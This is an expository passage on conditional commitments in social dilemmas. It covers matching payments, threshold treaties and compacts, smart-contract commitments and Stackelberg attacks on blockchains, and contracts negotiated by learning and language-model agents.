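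The players must still be willing to offer the matching payments. If all three offer 1/4 and player 3 withdraws the offer, a gift from player 1 or 2 returns only 5/6 of its cost to the giver. Players 1 and 2 then stop giving, and player 3 ends with 1 instead of 2. But if players 1 and 2 can change their offers, they could respond by matching only each other, at a rate of 1/2. Both would then get 4/3, and player 3 would get 7/3. Player 3 may therefore refuse to offer matching payments in the hope that they do this, which is the problem Dixit and Olson raised for voluntary agreements.

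The right matching rate also depends on what each player gains from the pot. If player 3 got only 1/3 from each unit in the pot, the other two would each have to match player 3's gifts in full for player 3 to break even. Like Tabarrok's sponsor, the players would need to know these gains to set suitable rates.

Matching payments also need an enforcer, because a player gains 1/9 by waiting for the others' gifts and then keeping the 1/3 unit it owes as a match. Whoever collects the payments only has to compare amounts, while a program can respond to another program before anyone has paid.

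### Treaties and compacts with a threshold

Governments use a similar device when they sign agreements that take effect only after enough others have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change would enter into force 30 days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had ratified it (Article 21). The emissions threshold prevented small emitters from bringing the treaty into force on their own. The parties met both conditions in October 2016, and the treaty took effect on 4 November.

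To check whether the Paris Agreement had met its threshold for taking effect, the United Nations had only to count ratifications and add up emission shares. The threshold didn't determine how much any country would cut. Each country sets its own target, and the treaty doesn't legally oblige it to reach that target or to cut more if others do. The treaty also doesn't lapse if members leave, so the other parties remained bound when the United States withdrew in November 2020. The conditional laws that Heitzig and colleagues propose would instead tie each country's cuts to those of the others.

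The US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact makes the action itself conditional. Member states agree to award their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. Oechssler credits Heitzig with pointing out that this is a working example of mutually conditional commitments.

The threshold protects states that join early. If members had fewer than 270 electoral votes between them, they could give them all to the winner of the national popular vote and the other candidate could still become president. Once they have 270, they decide the election whatever the other states do.

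*Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president* (Lopez 2026) reports that Virginia joined the compact in April 2026. This brought the compact to 222 electoral votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia, according to the campaign group National Popular Vote. In September 2026, it was still 48 votes short of taking effect, according to *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, an opponents' brief from the America First Policy Institute.

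The brief objects that if the compact had been in force, every member state would have had to give its electoral votes to Donald Trump, even though only a small minority of voters in most of those states had supported him. A state in that position would be tempted to leave as soon as it knew the result. To prevent this, the compact delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term until after the next president has qualified for office. This rule works only if courts enforce it, whereas a submitted program can't be withdrawn. The America First Policy Institute expects constitutional challenges as soon as the compact reaches 270 votes.

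## Smart contracts as conditional commitments

Unlike the National Popular Vote compact, which needs courts to hold its members to their promises, a smart contract carries out its own terms. It is a program on a blockchain, a record of accounts and payments that many computers jointly maintain. People can send money to the program, and its code then determines where the money goes. *Introduction to smart contracts*, on the Ethereum website, points out that two judges may interpret an ordinary contract differently, whereas a smart contract always gives the same result in the same circumstances.

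### A pledge written as code

The three neighbours who each value a good at 5 and need 9 to pay for it could write their assurance contract like this.

```
1. Until the deadline, accept a deposit of 3 from each neighbour
      and count the deposits.
2. After the deadline, if there are three deposits,
      pay 9 to the builder.
3. Otherwise, let each neighbour take their deposit back.
```

No organiser holds the money, so nobody can steal it or refuse a refund. Nobody can back out after others have paid, because each pledge is already a payment. After the deadline, someone has to send the program a message and pay a small fee to make it run, but the builder or the depositors have a reason to do so.

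The same method works for Tabarrok's refund bonus, which requires someone to enforce the sponsor's promise to pay. If the sponsor promises a bonus of 1 to each neighbour who pledges in a failed campaign, at most two neighbours can claim it, so the sponsor can deposit 2 in advance and the program can pay the bonuses automatically.

A smart contract controls only what people deposit in it, so it can't make a builder build anything or make a country cut its emissions. To respond to events outside the blockchain, it needs an oracle (a person or service that reports those events), and the oracle may be wrong.

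*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two contracts that hold a buyer's payment until delivery. One, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, works for digital files. The seller first publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract computes the hash of the delivered file and checks whether it matches the published one.

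The other contract, by Schwartzbach, covers goods delivered outside the blockchain. A buyer who complains must put down a deposit, and the seller can then concede or contest. A seller who contests must also put down a deposit, and an oracle decides who gets the money. With deposits equal to the price x and an oracle that is wrong with probability γ, dishonesty costs at least x(1 − 2γ), which is 7.2 for a price of 9 and an error rate of 10%. The three neighbours could pay their builder this way, but they would also need a rule for deciding when to complain.

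Even deposited money is safe only as long as the blockchain's users continue to accept its record. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took about $60 million. Ethereum changed its software to correct the mistake, which split the blockchain in two (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*).

### Comparing code on a blockchain

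Ethereum contracts can read one another's code, as programs do in a program game. At first, a contract had to copy another contract's code to check it, which was expensive for long programs. *EIP-1052* (Johnson and Bylica, 2018) proposed an instruction that returns only the hash of the code. One use it lists is checking whether another contract's code is on a list of permitted versions.

This is enough to build a real clique program. Suppose each player in the public goods game deploys a contract and deposits one unit in it. The contract looks up the hashes of the other two contracts and pays its unit into the pot if both match its own. Otherwise, it returns the unit to its owner.

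The hash covers a contract's code but not its stored data, such as the addresses of its owner and partners. Developers often make contracts upgradeable so that they can fix mistakes later. An upgradeable contract passes every request on to a second contract, whose address it keeps in its data. The owner can change what the contract does by changing that address, and the hash stays the same.

A clique contract that can't be upgraded is safe from this trick, since exact copies of it can't be upgraded either. A contract that accepts any code on a list is at risk if some of the listed code is upgradeable.

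Simulation is harder to carry out on a blockchain. Ethereum charges for each step of a computation and limits the steps in each transaction. Contracts that simulate one another therefore can't run forever, but one that reaches the limit fails without acting. Comparing two hashes takes very little computation, while three programs that simulate 20 earlier rounds need 60 runs even if they store their results.

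Shared randomness is easier to obtain. Ethereum adds transactions to its record in batches called blocks, and all contracts that run in the same block can read the same random number. The computer that assembles a block can influence this number to some extent by withholding the block if the result is unfavourable.

### The advantage of committing first

Players in Tennenholtz's model submit their programs simultaneously, whereas players on a blockchain deploy contracts one after another, and later players can read the earlier contracts. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this using game trees, in which each branch is a possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own later branches, and which ones they cut can depend on the contracts that others deploy afterwards.

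In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, player 2 either keeps a coin or gives it to player 1, and player 1 then decides whether to start a nuclear war. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because starting a war would also hurt player 1. If player 1 has already deployed a contract that automatically starts the war unless player 2 gives up the coin, player 2 gives it up.

When only one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits before the others. If both players in a two-player game have contracts, the one who deploys first has even more power, because that player's contract can punish the other for deploying the wrong contract. It only has to check whether the other contract is exactly the one demanded, without analysing its code.

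As with quorum programs, a player who commits first to keeping the unit can free-ride in the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2. If contracts can specify only definite actions, as in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, the second player does best with a contract to contribute if the third player commits to contributing, and the third player does so. The group's total payoff is then 5, compared with 3 without contracts and 6 if everyone contributed.

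Finding the best contract can be very difficult. For two contracts and any number of players, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm whose running time is at most proportional to the number of positions in the tree times the number of endings. The algorithm requires that players always know which moves the others have made. Without this condition, the problem is NP-complete for three players even if only one has a contract. Even if players see every move, the problem is PSPACE-hard with an unlimited number of contracts, which is probably harder still, and they conjecture that it is NP-complete with three.

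### Threats and counter-threats

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if contracts don't change its equilibrium payoffs, whatever order the players deploy them in. They prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players have contracts is also resilient when fewer do. When a trade already works well, resilience protects the participants from threats. It would be undesirable in a social dilemma, where contracts can help only if they change the equilibrium.

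The contract for digital files isn't resilient, though the one that uses an oracle is. Suppose the buyer values a file at 10, the price is 5 and each side deposits 2. The seller can deploy a contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who complies gets the file but loses the deposit, for a net gain of 3, while one who refuses gets the wrong file and a refund, and gains nothing. But the seller earns 5 whether or not the buyer disputes the right file, so the attack relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to harm others.

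With three players, whether a threat succeeds can depend on when the third player commits. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, player 1 decides whether player 2 or player 3 will choose the outcome. Player 2 can choose between C and D, and player 3 between A and B.

| Player | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | C, A, D, B |
| 3 | C, B, A, D |

Without contracts, player 1 lets player 2 choose, and the outcome is C. If player 1 commits first and player 2 second, player 1 can threaten to let player 3 choose unless player 2 commits to D. Player 3 would choose B, which is player 2's worst outcome, so player 2 commits to D.

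Player 3 can prevent this by committing first, before the other two players, and making its commitment to choose A conditional on player 1 making the threat. Player 2 prefers A to D and would no longer give in, so player 1 would gain nothing from the threat. Committing last doesn't help player 3, because by then player 2 has already responded to the threat and player 3 would only lose by choosing A over B.

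Players could try to imitate simultaneous submission by first publishing only the hashes of their contracts and revealing the code once everyone has published a hash. But a player who wants to make a threat could reveal their code early.

### Buyers who combine against a seller

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on auctions of identical items that requires at least three buyers. Suppose a seller has two items, buyers 1, 2 and 3 value an item at 3, 5 and 8 respectively, and everyone knows these values. The two highest bidders win and pay their bids. Normally, buyers 2 and 3 each bid just over 3, which is enough to beat buyer 1.

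Now suppose buyer 3 first deploys a contract that bids two cents if both other buyers commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 3. If they agree, buyer 3 gets an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the remaining item.

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Attack led by buyer 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8 | about 0 |
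| Attack led by buyer 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | about 0 |

All the buyers gain if buyer 3 leads. Buyer 1 can also lead, by threatening to bid just over 5 if the others refuse. Carrying out this threat would cost buyer 1 about 2, but the contract makes it credible. Buyer 3 then agrees to the lottery, although they get 4 from it instead of the 5 they would get in an ordinary auction.

Ethereum users bid for space in each block in much the same way, so whoever assembles the block could lose most of the income from these bids. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that, if buyers' values are uniformly distributed, the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to 53% more buyers than items. The leader can win over buyers with unusually high values by promising them items too. The analysis assumes that buyers know one another's values and are indifferent to risk, and that running a contract costs almost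 nothing.

A later paper, *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), describes a similar attack on a market with several vendors and one buyer. One vendor deploys a contract first, and complying is then an equilibrium for everyone else.

### Contracts between learning agents

Contracts can also change what players earn from their actions instead of fixing the actions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes payments between the agents, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept.

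In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if a single agent makes the proposals and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total payoff. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out.) This avoids the bad equilibria that the folk theorem for programs allows, but the proposer can take the whole gain. In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the proposer can charge each of the others 1 for signing. They are left with 1 each,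 the same as without the contract, and the proposer ends up with 4. The theorem no longer holds if several agents can make proposals.

In one experiment, two, four or eight agents each chose how much of a unit to invest in a pot with a multiplier of 1.2. The contracts charged each agent θ per unit it didn't invest and shared the money among the others. An agent loses 1 − 1.2/n overall by investing a unit, so to make investing worthwhile, θ has to exceed 0.4 for two agents, 0.7 for four and 0.85 for eight. Agents trained with contracts achieved much higher total payoffs than agents trained separately or those that could only give one another gifts. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the highest possible total for all three group sizes.

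Agents can't always pay each other. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), learning agents instead propose plans for their own actions and then decide whether to commit. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method in which agents were committed only if they all proposed the same joint plan, a requirement much like that of a clique program.

### Contracts negotiated by language models

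*CoopEval* tested six language-model agents, based on models from 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. Without any mechanism, average payoffs were 7% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation. Mediators raised this to 70% and contracts to 80%. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-earning models became more common, both figures rose to almost 100%.

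In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. The gains varied by model, however. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% across the four games when contracts were available, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. Everyone rejecting every contract and defecting also remains an equilibrium. All the agents make proposals and then vote on them, unlike in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem.

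*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language. In its game, two copies of the same model move across a board of red and blue squares. One starts with chips for the red squares and the other with chips for the blue ones, so they often need each other's help to reach the goal. They can promise to give chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average.

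The pairs' average total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum with contracts in code that made the payments automatically. When a contract was in ordinary language, another model read the negotiation and judged whether the contract covered each move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79% of the time with code contracts, 61% without a contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

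Wyse and colleagues found that the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with the other kind, and often gave the contract as their reason for declining a trade. The difference therefore doesn't show that the judge enforced agreements badly.

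Contracts written in code mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, while the other player's didn't change significantly. A player who gains nothing from a contract has little reason to sign it, but the models accepted 86% of the contracts they negotiated.
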